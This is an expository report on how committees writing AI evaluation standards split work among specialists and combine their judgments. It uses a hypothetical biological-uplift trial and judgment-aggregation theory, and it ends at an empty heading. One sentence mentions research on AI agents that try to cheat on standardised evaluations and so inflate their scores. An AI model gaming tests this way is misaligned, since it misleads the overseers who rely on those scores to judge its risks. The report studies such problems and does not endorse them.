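# How standard-setting committees for AI evaluations divide and pool specialist knowledge

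## The committees that write AI evaluation standards and the knowledge they need

An AI evaluation standard is a document that sets out how to test AI models or report the results. It might specify which tasks to give a model, how often to repeat them, how much effort testers should put into getting good performance from it, and which details must accompany a published score. Smith reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026) that organisations increasingly rely on automated tests when deciding which AI systems to buy or deploy, but the standards that would make those tests valid and repeatable are still at an early stage.

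In this report, a "committee" is any expert body that drafts an evaluation standard, whatever its legal form. It may be a subcommittee of national delegations, a government office that takes outside advice, or a group of specialists from competing companies. Smaller working groups within the committee usually draft one part or one document each. The drafting requires knowledge of machine learning, statistics, law and the field being tested, such as biology or cybersecurity. Nobody masters all of these, so a committee has to combine the knowledge of specialists who often cannot check each other's contributions.

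### Formal standards, guidance, codes and norms

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines a standard, in the narrow sense, as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that gives rules or guidelines for repeated use. Consensus means agreement without sustained opposition on important points. It need not be unanimous, so a delegation can let a clause pass even if it dislikes it. *The International AI Standards Landscape*, a presentation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses this definition to distinguish formal standards from the voluntary guidelines that government agencies produce. An agency can consult widely on a guideline and then decide the text itself.

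A code of practice is closer to law. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice lists measures developers can use to show they meet certain duties under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI. Signing is voluntary. Industry norms, which are practices that companies agree among themselves or promise in public, are looser still. In the White House Accord of September 2026, technology executives agreed to establish voluntary standards and to let independent auditors assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

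All four kinds are evaluation standards in the wide sense if they tell people how to test models or report the results, and text moves between them. NIST runs a pilot that produces "zero drafts", early texts that it hands over to formal standards bodies. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* describes a task group that will work with outside organisations to develop such drafts on testing. NIST started the pilot because people in the field repeatedly told it that they needed some standards as soon as possible and expertise from a very wide range of people. These demands conflict, because hearing from each extra group takes time. To try to meet both, NIST publishes an outline, takes comments, publishes a draft, and takes comments again before submitting the text. NIST presents this process as an experiment, and whether it will be both faster and broader is an open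 question.

### The main bodies in December 2026

The bodies that matter most for testing advanced models differ more in their membership than in the legal force of the documents they issue.

| Body | Who sits on it | What it issues | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 | Experts from national standards bodies worldwide | International AI standards, including a series on testing | No, unless a law or contract requires it |
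| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | Experts from European national standards bodies | European AI standards, many in support of the AI Act | No, but some can give a legal presumption of compliance |
| NIST and its centre CAISSI | US government staff, with advice from outside organisations | Guidelines, statistical methods, tests of models | No |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Government representatives from nine countries and the EU | Shared testing practices and joint exercises | No |
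| Drafters of the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Independent experts, with input from companies, academics and civil society | The Code, published in July 2025 | Signing is voluntary; the duties in the AI Act bind |
| Frontier Model Forum | Specialists from member companies, among them Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI | Technical reports and briefs on safety practice | No |

None of these documents is binding by itself. Laws, contracts and buyers' terms give them force, most strongly in Europe. Once the European Commission cites a JTC 21 standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the matching requirements of the AI Act. A company may take another route, but then it has to show that it meets those requirements.

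NIST says much of the work on formal AI standards takes place in SC 42, a committee ISO shares with the International Electrotechnical Commission. Enterprise Singapore expected more than 35 national bodies and over 250 experts to attend the committee's April 2026 plenary (*Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*, 2026). The agenda included a Singaporean proposal, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for a common method of testing generative AI by benchmarking (scoring a model on a set of tasks) and red teaming (attacking it on purpose to find failures). Most of SC 42's projects are similarly general. The ones NIST lists as contributing to cover terminology, synthetic data, software quality and incident reports, among other topics, and none of their titles mentions biological misuse.

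The American centre comes closer to that subject. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that President Trump had replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in an order of 29 September 2026. The centre's newest name and the "SI" now in NIST's titles follow that change.

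CAISSI is small for its job. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In November, CAISSI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular models. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political influence over the findings, while others think the closer tie could bring the centre prominence and money.

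The International Network gives its members a place to compare methods. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* lists the members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. They founded it in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes and confirmed its present name in December 2025, when the UK became coordinator.

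### An example: testing for help with a biological attack

A committee might have to write a standard for testing whether a model gives real help to someone attempting a biological attack. Evaluators call such help "uplift", meaning what a person can do with the model beyond what the same person could do without it. Committees already face this kind of task. On 24 November 2026, for example, NIST opened an initial public draft on evaluating uplift, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for comment until 22 February.

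The committee's first difficulty is the word "help". A model that passes a biology exam knows things that could help an attacker, but so does a library. The committee has to name its construct, the ability or property that the test is meant to measure, and several are available: how much biology the model knows, how well it spots mistakes in a procedure, or how far it raises a novice's chance of success. Only the last is uplift proper, and it can be written as a difference between two probabilities:

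uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success without it)

where "success" means finishing some harmless task that stands in for the dangerous one. Even this leaves a good deal open. The people working without the model might have an internet search engine, or an older model, or only books, and the measured uplift will shrink or grow accordingly.

NIST AI 800-2, a January 2026 draft on automated benchmarks, recommends that evaluators specify both the construct they are measuring and how they intend to use the result. Smith adds that, according to the draft, automated benchmarks work best on structured, stable tasks with answers that testers can verify, and less well where a human is part of what is being tested. Uplift involves a human by definition, so although an exam-style benchmark can serve as a cheap early warning, a committee that wants to measure uplift itself will also need trials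 with people, which are slow and expensive.

The committee decides whom to recruit for a trial and which step the harmless task should imitate based on a threat model, an account of who could cause harm, by what steps, and where an AI model would help. A lone novice, a small group with one trained biologist and a state programme all lack different things. Clear explanations of textbook material might help the novice a great deal but the state programme not at all. A written test may capture most of the main obstacle if that obstacle is planning, but will miss it if it is manual skill. An error in the threat model therefore undermines the trial's results, however careful the measurement.

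The committee must also specify how much effort testers should put into capability elicitation, which means using prompting, tools and tuning to get the best performance a model can give. A model may refuse a question or answer it badly when asked plainly, but answer it well once it has software tools and several attempts. A low score may therefore mean that the model cannot do the task or that the testers gave up too early. Scores can also be too high if a model cheats. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) mentions the centre's research on AI agents that try to cheat on standardised evaluations.

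A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, so it helps to remove the model's refusals. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that developers often give the centre versions with reduced or no safeguards, and that it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May. A safety evaluation restores the safeguards and tests whether the model could still cause or help cause harm. This second kind is the one that matters for our imagined attacker, and its result depends on how persistent the attacker is. The centre has found that security benchmarks often overestimate how well models withstand attackers who adapt, so a standard that prescribes one fixed list of attacks would probably overstate a model's security.

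### Who holds the knowledge

Laboratory biologists know which steps defeat beginners and whether a harmless task is a fair substitute for a dangerous one. They work in universities, public health institutes and biosecurity organisations such as the non-profit SecureBio. Some of their knowledge is tacit, meaning they cannot fully put it into words. A biologist may see at once that a procedure will fail but struggle to explain why in a scoring rule.

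Intelligence and security agencies, along with research organisations such as RAND, hold most of the knowledge about attackers, and much of it is secret. The American arrangement for gaining access to it is a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which the centre chairs. As of March 2026, NIST listed the other members as the departments of Homeland Security, Energy and War, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. Edwards notes that the centre's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow testing in classified settings. This solves the testers' access problem, but a public standard still cannot include the secret evidence for its threat model.

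Developers, who know their own models and have a commercial interest in the result, have the most skill in capability elicitation. Third-party evaluators, which test models they did not develop, also have some. One of them, the research non-profit METR, has a cooperation agreement with the centre, as do SecureBio and RAND. Such agreements give the centre access to private benchmarks, while its memoranda with leading developers give it access to models before and after release.

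The NIST AI Consortium draws on a wider pool. It had about 280 member organisations when NIST renamed it in 2026, and one of its six new task groups deals with chemical and biological security. It is hard to judge how much that group's predecessors contributed. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that NIST has not published records of the consortium's meetings or accomplishments.

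Statisticians in universities and at NIST know what conclusions a score supports. *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* (Jamison, 2026) describes NIST AI 800-3, which separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, its accuracy on those questions is 80%. If the questions are a random sample from a large pool, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, and the model's accuracy on the pool could plausibly be anything from about 72% to 88%. NIST also recommends generalised linear mixed models, a family of regressions that can allow for differences in difficulty between questions. These regressions measure uncertainty more precisely if the analyst specifies them correctly.

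The uncertainty is much greater in trials with people. Suppose 8 of 20 participants succeed with the model and 5 of 20 succeed without it. The estimated uplift is 15 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from about −14 to +44 points, so the result is consistent with both a useless model and a very dangerous one.

The committees also need legal knowledge, which is easy to overlook. A tester who tries to break a model's safeguards may be violating the developer's terms of service, so the centre's memoranda include a waiver. Trials on people need consent and ethical review, findings about weapons may fall under secrecy rules, and a standard meant to support the AI Act has to match the Act's wording. Company counsel, government lawyers and regulators each know some of this, usually for one country.

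### Three tasks for any committee

A committee in this position has to divide the question, gather the knowledge and combine it. The parts of the question depend on one another, even if biologists handle the biology and statisticians handle the sample size. A statistician can work out that a trial needs roughly 150 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 25% to 40%. But judging whether a rise of that size matters takes knowledge of biology and attackers. If a rise of 5 points would already be alarming, the trial has to be many times larger and is perhaps impossible.

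The committee has to recruit experts or obtain their knowledge, which is difficult when some work for the companies under test, some may not speak freely, and some cannot fully explain their own skill. It then has to combine what it has gathered, even where the experts disagree. A biologist may believe that the need for hands-on skill stops nearly all novices, while a security analyst may believe that determined groups find a way around it. Each may be right about the cases they have seen, but the standard still has to specify which task a tester should set, whom to recruit and what result should cause concern.

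## How the work is split among groups of specialists

A committee writing a standard for biological uplift trials has to decide which group will write which part. It can divide the standard by risk domain, discipline, stage of testing or level of abstraction, and committees usually mix these. Each division lets some people work closely together, but certain questions fall between groups and may end up with no one responsible for them.

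### Four ways to divide a standard

A committee can divide its work by risk domain, giving biology to one group, cybersecurity to another, and so on. Biologists and security analysts can then build the threat model and the test together, and if some evidence about biological attacks is secret, only one group needs clearances to see it. But each group also has to decide how often to repeat a test and how much effort to put into capability elicitation, and the groups may well choose differently. It is also unclear who decides whether a "high" biological risk is as serious as a "high" cyber risk.

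Grouping members by discipline puts statisticians with statisticians and lawyers with lawyers. This makes recruitment easy and lets members check each other's work. They are also more likely than generalists to answer questions in their own field correctly. But uplift raises many questions that belong to no single field, such as how large a rise in success should cause alarm.

A committee can instead divide the work by stage of testing. One group describes the threat, the next designs the test, and others interpret the results and decide what the developer must do about them. Each group hands a finished document to the next, so everyone knows whose turn it is. But problems found at a later stage can require changes to an earlier one. If the threat group asks for a six-month laboratory trial, the test designers may find that nobody can pay for it, and by then the threat group may have disbanded.

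When a committee divides work by level of abstraction, it separates deciding what to measure from deciding how to measure it. A biosecurity expert who cannot read evaluation code can still debate what counts as help from a model, and programmers can replace an old tool without reopening that debate. Someone still has to check that the test matches the definition, which requires understanding both.

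### The groups of SC 42

SC 42, the international AI committee, divides its work mostly by subject. It has more than 800 experts and 61 active projects, according to the *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) from ISO/IEC JTC 1, its parent committee for information technology. SC 42 runs five working groups (WGs) alone and shares six joint working groups (JWGs) with committees that already cover part of the subject.

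| Group | Subject | Shared with the committee on |
|---|---|---|
| WG 1 | Foundational standards, including terminology | – |
| WG 2 | Data | – |
| WG 3 | Trustworthiness | – |
| WG 4 | Use cases and applications | – |
| WG 5 | Computational approaches | – |
| JWG 2 | Testing of AI-based systems | Software and systems engineering (SC 7) |
| JWG 3 | AI in health informatics | Health informatics |
| JWG 4 | Functional safety | Industrial control systems |
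| JWG 5 | Natural language processing | Language and terminology |
| JWG 6 | Checking that AI systems conform to standards | Conformity assessment |
| JWG 7 | AI in financial systems | Financial services |

The numbering of the joint groups starts at 2 because SC 42 disbanded JWG 1, on governance, once its standard came out in 2022.

SC 42 took several years to settle on a group for testing. According to a committee history by ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), in 2019 SC 42 divided a set of questions about engineering AI systems among three groups. WG 2 received data quality, and WG 3 looked for gaps in the existing methods of checking whether a system works as intended. WG 3 and WG 4 shared the question of how to write acceptance criteria, the conditions a system must meet to pass. In 2021 WG 3 had a proposal on testing AI systems, and SC 42 suggested working on it with SC 7, which already had a series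 of standards on software testing. The two committees now share a group, JWG 2.

Even the joint group did not prevent overlap. In 2024 SC 7 proposed a new standard on testing machine learning systems while JWG 2 was still drafting one on a similar subject. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions from the 13th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) show that SC 42 wanted SC 7 to drop the project and contribute anything missing to the joint draft. SC 42 also asked for the project to go to JWG 2 if it went ahead. Six months later SC 42 agreed to JWG 2's plan for a series on testing AI, numbered 42119. The series includes parts such as an overview of testing and a standard for systems that do not learn after deployment. The 2025 plan assigned the number 42119-8 to systems that keep learning, but that number now belongs to Singapore's proposal on benchmarking and red teaming.

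An uplift standard could cause a similar dispute. It would cover testing, which suggests assigning it to JWG 2, but also harm, which seems to fall under trustworthiness, and what people can do with a model's help, which is close to WG 4's work on human-machine teaming.

Vocabulary is another source of friction. Filip's *WG 3 Convenor Closing Report* (2024) lists coordinating concepts across groups as a key issue. One example is human oversight, which belongs to WG 3, and human-machine teaming, which belongs to WG 4. Others are transparency, explainability and verification. SC 42 passed the terminology problem to WG 1 (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary*, 2024), but WG 1 also has to keep the shared dictionary up to date. Work on extending that dictionary to generative AI was still under way in summer 2026 (U.S. National Committee of the IEC, *USNC Current*,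 2026). Without shared definitions, two groups can agree on a sentence about uplift but mean different things by it, for example if only one of them counts software tools as part of "the model".

SC 42 also has liaisons, which give committees access to each other's documents. ISO lists 74 committees that can read SC 42's papers, including the one on statistical methods. Another 29 organisations outside ISO have liaison status, including MLCommons, an industry consortium that produces AI benchmarks. ISO's biotechnology committee is not among the 74 committees. The nearest match is the health informatics committee, which has a subcommittee on genomic data. SC 42 could therefore get help with the statistics of an uplift trial through its existing liaisons, but for laboratory experience it would have to rely on national delegations or set up a new liaison.

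### The NIST consortium and the EU Code

The NIST AI Consortium divides its work in several ways. NIST announced six task groups when it renamed the consortium in May 2026. Two produce documents: zero drafts on testing, and templates for describing datasets, models and tests. Two work on methods, looking for gaps in evaluation science and developing a tool kit for assessing risks. The other two have narrower fields. BENGAL, which NIST runs with the US intelligence research agency IARPA, studies how language models fail, with the aim of using the models in intelligence analysis. A chemical and biological security group is restarting after its work in the earlier consortium.

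An uplift trial would concern at least four of these groups, and none is obviously responsible for all of it. The biological group knows about the threat, the evaluation methods group knows about measurement, and the documentation group knows what a report should contain. The zero-draft group would prepare the text for a standards body.

NIST recruits by discipline, and the disciplines do not match the task groups exactly. Its call for members, updated in October 2026, asks for expertise in areas such as psychometrics (the measurement of mental abilities and traits), economic analysis and security vulnerabilities. Biology is not on the list, although a biosecurity organisation can still apply. Members also cannot easily bring in an expert for a single question. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* explain that individuals cannot join by themselves, and that each organisation's agreement with NIST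 must name everyone who contributes, even informally or temporarily. A statistician who needs a virologist's help for an afternoon has to find one already named in an agreement, or wait for NIST to amend an agreement. NIST did not expect the consortium's work to resume in earnest until August 2026, so it is too early to know how much this matters.

The drafters of the EU Code divided their work mainly by stage. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists one working group on transparency and copyright and three on systemic risk, the AI Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The systemic-risk groups covered risk assessment, technical mitigation and governance. For biological uplift, for example, one group considers how to test for it, another which safeguards a worrying result calls for, and the third who inside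 the company is responsible. The safeguards group needs to know which results count as worrying before it can decide how to respond to them.

The chairs and vice-chairs, whom the Commission's AI Office had appointed, combined the four groups' parts into one draft. They published it on 14 November 2024 as the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* and asked for written comments within two weeks. Meanwhile, they met the working groups, took questions and ran polls. The European Commission reports that they presented a summary of these meetings to the full plenary. They also received 354 written submissions and heard from model developers in separate workshops. They had little time for all this material and explained in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that they had therefore concentrated on clarifying the text, adding details and refining their approach.

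The chairs simplified the structure in the third draft, and the final Code has three chapters: transparency, copyright, and safety and security. One working group's subject became the first two chapters, and the subjects of the three systemic-risk groups became the third. Moving text across group boundaries like this is much easier when a few people are responsible for drafting the whole document, but they have to understand every part well enough to notice when two parts conflict.

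### Separating the concept from the instrument

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, work out the division by level of abstraction in detail. They argue that evaluating generative AI is a social science measurement problem, similar to measuring democracy or ideology, because the things that evaluators care about are abstract and people disagree about what they mean. They adapt a framework by Adcock and Collier that has four levels:

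- The background concept is the whole range of things people might mean by a term.
- The systematised concept is one explicit definition, which ties the term to things that testers can observe.
- The measurement instruments are the procedures and tools that put the definition into practice, such as scoring rules and instructions for human raters.
- The measurements are the results.

In the running example, the levels might look like this.

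| Level | In an uplift trial | Who is well placed to dispute it |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Any way a model could help someone attempt a biological attack | Anyone with a stake in the result |
| Systematised concept | The rise in a novice's chance of completing a harmless laboratory task within eight weeks, compared with a novice who has only internet search | Biologists and security analysts |
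| Instruments | Recruitment rules, random assignment, laboratory protocol, the model's tools, scoring sheet | Statisticians, test builders and laboratory staff |
| Measurement | 60 of 150 people succeed with the model and 38 of 150 without it, a rise of about 15 points | Anyone who can check the data and the calculation |

The framework helps a committee identify what kind of disagreement it is having. A biologist might object that the eight-week task leaves out the step at which most beginners fail, which is a problem with the definition that a better scoring sheet will not solve. If a statistician instead objects that the scorers knew which participants had used the model, the committee can fix that without changing the definition.

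The paper's main example is text that demeans social groups. Wallach and colleagues define it through linguistic patterns, such as comparing a group to animals, and count how often each pattern occurs. Someone with a disability who knows nothing about the software could point out that the list omits calling disabled people "inspirational", and an auditor with no view on what is demeaning might find a bug that leaves one pattern out of the total.

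If evaluators don't define a concept, raters have to supply their own definition. Wallach and colleagues describe this problem in StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping. Both gave only a broad definition of a stereotype, so crowdworkers had to decide whether, for example, a factually true generalisation counts as one.

The levels are hard to keep separate in practice. Wallach and colleagues accept that evaluators often have to revise the definition because of cost and feasibility. They add that when tests of two similar concepts give very different results, the fault may lie in a definition, an instrument or both. The division of labour is even less clear in a laboratory trial, because designing the protocol takes as much biological knowledge as defining the task. A committee that consulted its biologists only on the definition would probably end up with a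 bad trial. Wallach and colleagues support the framework with argument and examples but do not compare evaluations that used it with evaluations that did not, so its practical benefit is plausible but unproven.

### The cost of joining the parts

Software engineers have faced a similar problem for decades. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), David Parnas compared two designs for a small indexing program. In the first, each processing step had its own module, but every module relied on the same way of storing text, so changing the storage method meant changing all of them. In the second, each module hid from the other modules a decision that was likely to change, so a new storage method affected only one module.

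By this reasoning, a committee should keep the material that changes fastest in one part of the standard. Methods of capability elicitation change whenever better tools appear, whereas a good definition of uplift might last for years. An elicitation group could keep its methods in an annex and update them freely if no other part of the standard depended on the details, but the threshold for concern does depend on them.

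When one group sets the threshold for concern and another writes the elicitation instructions, the second group's choices can determine whether a model crosses the threshold. Suppose the threshold is an uplift of 15 percentage points, and 25% of participants succeed without the model. If 32% succeed with the model in a plain chat window, the uplift is 7 points, which is below the threshold. If 43% succeed when they also have software tools and a day of coaching, the uplift is 18 points, which is above it.

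If the threshold group thinks real attackers might get 10 points more out of the model than the testers do, it could add a safety margin by lowering the threshold from 15 points to 5. But the statisticians would then need about 1,250 people in each group of the trial, instead of 150, to detect a rise from 25% to 30%. The committee might decide that better elicitation would cost less than a larger trial and send the question back to the elicitation group.

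In *How Do Committees Invent?* (1968), Melvin Conway gave a general reason to expect such trouble. He argued that an organisation's designs copy its lines of communication, because two parts fit together only if their designers have talked to each other. In one of his examples, an organisation assigned five people to one compiler (a program that translates code for a computer) and three to another, and the compilers ran in five and three phases respectively. SC 42's separate projects on oversight and human-machine teaming fit this pattern, although SC 42 also creates groups to suit its projects, so the influence probably runs in both directions. The EU Code fits too, if we look at the chairs who wrote the text together rather than the four groups that advised them.

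More communication would help, but it takes experts a lot of time. SC 42's eleven groups form 55 possible pairs. SC 42's timetable for its October 2024 meeting week had most groups working in parallel between an opening and a closing plenary, so an expert could not follow them all. Filip counted 41 teleconferences in WG 3 alone in the six months before that meeting. One WG 3 project, on the robustness of neural networks, still had to cancel two meetings because nobody had contributed enough material. The business plan lists "call fatigue" among the challenges of SC 42's growth.

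It often takes less work to assign a question to one group and let that group bring in experts from others. In May, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) assigned resource-efficient software, which concerns at least three of its subcommittees, to SC 39, the subcommittee that deals with sustainability. SC 39 plans to write a report with experts from SC 7 and SC 42.

For an uplift standard, the threshold, the elicitation method and the sample size are the best candidates for a single group to own, because changing any of them can force changes to the others. That group could include biologists, security analysts, statisticians and people skilled in elicitation, while other groups handle terminology and report templates. If the committee cannot bring those people together, the threshold group should at least record, next to the number, which tools it assumes participants have, how much coaching they get and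 how long they may work. A later change to any of these assumptions should prompt a review of the threshold.

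## When dividing a question among specialists gives better answers

A committee that has split its question among several groups must eventually combine their answers. A majority vote on each point can produce a contradiction even when every expert is consistent. In *Group knowledge and group rationality* (2005), the philosopher Christian List worked out when this happens, and when specialists who vote only on their own part of a question do better than a whole committee voting on everything. His analysis is mathematical, so its value to a real committee depends on how well its assumptions fit.

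### A majority that contradicts itself

Suppose the committee on biological uplift agrees that a model gives an attacker real help if and only if two conditions hold. The model must clearly raise a novice's chance of finishing the harmless laboratory task, and the task must be a fair substitute for the dangerous one. Three experts vote as follows.

| | The model raises success on the task | The task is a fair substitute | The model gives real help |
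|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expert 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Expert 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each expert's answers are consistent, but the majority's are not, because the committee has accepted both conditions and rejected the conclusion that follows from them. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars already knew a version of it from courts with several judges, as List explains in *Collective Wisdom*. Most judges may find that a valid contract existed, and most may find that the defendant's action would breach such a contract, while most also find the defendant not liable.

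Numerical estimates can clash in the same way. Suppose the three experts think that novices succeed 45%, 40% and 30% of the time with the model, and 40%, 15% and 20% of the time without it. Their estimates of the uplift are then 5, 25 and 10 percentage points. The median (middle) estimates of the two success rates are 40% and 20%, which implies an uplift of 20 points, but the median estimate of the uplift is 10. If the threshold for concern is 15 points, the verdict depends on whether the committee takes the medians of the success rates or the median of the uplift. Using averages instead avoids this problem when the quantity is a difference, as uplift is, but not when it is a product. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) illustrates this with forecasts of productivity, employment and GDP, where the average forecast for GDP is not the product of the other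 two averages.

A cleverer voting rule would not solve the problem. List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no method of combining yes-or-no judgments on connected questions can guarantee complete and consistent answers while meeting three conditions:

- Universal domain: the method works for every combination of judgments, provided that each person's own judgments are complete and consistent.
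- Anonymity: everyone's judgments have equal weight.
- Systematicity: the group's answer to a question depends only on the members' answers to that question, and in the same way for every question.

The three experts above show why. Two agree that the model raises success, two agree that the task is a fair substitute, and two agree that the model does not give real help. Anonymity and systematicity require the committee to treat these statements alike, because each has two supporters. If it accepts all of them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects all of them, it must conclude that the model gives real help even though neither condition holds, which is also a contradiction.

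So the committee has to give up at least one condition. It could drop universal domain and hope that discussion removes the combinations of views that make majority judgments inconsistent. Majority voting is consistent, for example, if the members can be lined up so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. The majority then always agrees with the person in the middle. But a committee cannot count on its members' views lining up like this. Dropping anonymity alone is worse, because the only methods left let one person decide everything.

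The committee could also leave some questions unanswered. In the example, requiring more than two-thirds support would avoid the contradiction, but the committee would then accept nothing, which wouldn't help people who need a standard. List finds it more promising to drop systematicity. The committee then treats some questions as premises, votes on those, and derives the conclusion from the results.

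### Voting on the conclusion or on its premises

A committee can be consistent and still be wrong, so List also compares how often different procedures reach the truth. List starts with Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which concerns a single yes-or-no question. If each member has the same probability r of being right, r is above one half, and members make their errors independently, a majority is more likely to be right than any one member. Its reliability approaches 100% as the group grows. At r = 0.6, the majority is right about 65% of the time in a committee of three and about 73% in a committee of nine.

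A unanimity rule wastes this advantage. The chance that all n members recognise a true statement is rⁿ, while the chance that they avoid jointly accepting a false one is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. For ten members at r = 0.6, these come to about 0.6% and more than 99.9%. The high figure flatters the rule, since people who almost never all agree will rarely all agree on a mistake. (Consensus in standards bodies demands less than unanimity, so these figures do not apply to it directly.)

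Suppose a conclusion is true only if k separate premises are all true. If a member judges each premise correctly with probability r, independently of the others, the member recognises a true conclusion with probability rᵏ. With three premises and r = 0.7, this is 0.7³, or about 34%. Most members will then miss a true conclusion, so a majority vote on the conclusion gets worse as the committee grows. This happens whenever r is below the k-th root of 0.5, which is about 0.71 for two premises, 0.79 for three and 0.84 for four.

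Voting on each premise separately avoids this problem, because members only need to be better than chance on each premise for Condorcet's theorem to work in their favour. List calls this the premise-based procedure. In the distributed version, the committee splits into groups of specialists, and each group votes on a single premise.

We can compare the procedures in a small committee by adding a third premise to the example, that real attackers get stuck at the step the task imitates. The committee has nine members, who might be three statisticians, three biologists and three security analysts. The false-alarm column assumes that exactly one premise is false.

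| Procedure | Chance of recognising a model that gives real help | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One member decides everything, r = 0.7 | 34% | 15% |
| All nine vote on the conclusion, r = 0.7 | 16% | 0.5% |
| All nine vote on each premise, r = 0.7 | 73% | 8% |
| Three specialists vote on each premise, r = 0.8 | 72% | 8% |
| Three specialists vote on each premise, r = 0.9 | 92% | 3% |

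A majority of nine is right about 90% of the time on each premise, and 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.90 gives the 73%, which is also the chance that the committee gets all three premises right. When the nine vote on the conclusion instead, they spot a dangerous model less often than a single member would. They hardly ever raise a false alarm, but a safety committee probably cares more about missing a dangerous model.

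Hartmann, Pigozzi and Sprenger (2009), in *Reliable Methods of Judgment Aggregation*, checked how robust the advantage of voting on premises is by calculating results for two premises and a range of group sizes and abilities. Voting on premises usually did better than voting on the conclusion, but it did worse in small groups whose members were barely better than chance. In those calculations each premise was as likely to be true as false, so the conclusion was false 75% of the time. A committee that always said no would have been right that often without knowing anything, and voting on the conclusion gets some of its apparent accuracy in the same way.

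Hartmann and colleagues also treated a false acceptance of the conclusion as worse than a false rejection, in a group of eleven members with r = 0.7. Voting on premises still gave the best results. In the uplift example, a false acceptance is a false alarm, which is probably the less harmful mistake, so the case for voting on premises is stronger there. Making the two premises depend on each other changed the results only modestly.

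### How much better the specialists have to be

When a committee divides its members among the premises, fewer people vote on each one, so the specialists have to be more accurate than the full committee's members to compensate. List calculated how accurate they must be in committees of about 50.

| Premises and committee size | Break-even if members start at 0.52 | Start at 0.60 | Start at 0.75 |
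|---|---|---|---|
| 2 premises, 50 members | 0.5281 | 0.6393 | 0.8315 |
| 3 premises, 51 members | 0.5343 | 0.6682 | 0.8776 |
| 4 premises, 52 members | 0.5394 | 0.6915 | 0.9098 |

List describes the required gains in accuracy as small, which is fair for members who start near chance but less so for more accurate ones. As a rough rule, when a question is split into k premises, the specialists' margin over chance has to be about √k times the original margin. With four premises, a margin of 0.10 has to double to about 0.20, and List's exact figure is 0.1915. The rule overstates the gain that already accurate members need, but it shows why each further split is harder to justify unless people know their part much better.

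In the nine-member committee, the specialists' accuracy has to rise from 0.7 to about 0.81 for dividing the question to work as well as not dividing it. That seems plausible for the biologists, who should be much better than statisticians at judging whether a laboratory task is a fair substitute. It is less clear for the security analysts, who may have had little chance to find out how good their judgments are because few people have ever attempted a biological attack with an AI model's help.

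The committee could also let everyone vote on every question but give better judges more weight. If members' errors are independent, the best weight for each member is proportional to log(r/(1 − r)), where r is that member's probability of being right, a formula List takes from Ben-Yashar and Nitzan. A member who is right 90% of the time then gets about 2.6 times the weight of one who is right 70% of the time.

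Suppose a committee of nine has three specialists on each of three premises, and each member is right 90% of the time on their own premise and 70% of the time on the other two. If only the specialists vote on each premise, the committee gets all three premises right 92% of the time. If all nine vote on every premise, it gets all three right 91% of the time with equal weights and 94% with the best weights. Excluding the other members therefore makes little difference. Having specialists who are right 90% of the time matters more, and the best reason to give them only one premise is that they might be less careful if they had to judge all three.

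In *Optimal Truth-Tracking Rules for the Aggregation of Incomplete Judgments*, Terzopoulou and Endriss assume that people are less accurate when they judge two premises than when they concentrate on one, and prove that the logarithmic weights are still best. In a group of three who are right 60% of the time when judging both premises, it is better to have two members concentrate on one premise each if this raises their accuracy above 64.8%, which is the accuracy of a majority of three people who divide their attention.

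Setting the weights requires knowing how accurate each person is, which Terzopoulou and Endriss acknowledge is often unrealistic. Accuracy is especially hard to determine in a standards committee, which may never learn whether its judgment about an attacker was right. Hartmann and colleagues calculated what happens when an official misjudges the members' accuracy while combining a committee's votes with their own prior beliefs. Overestimating accuracy did little harm, but underestimating it led to very unreliable conclusions.

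### Errors that specialists share

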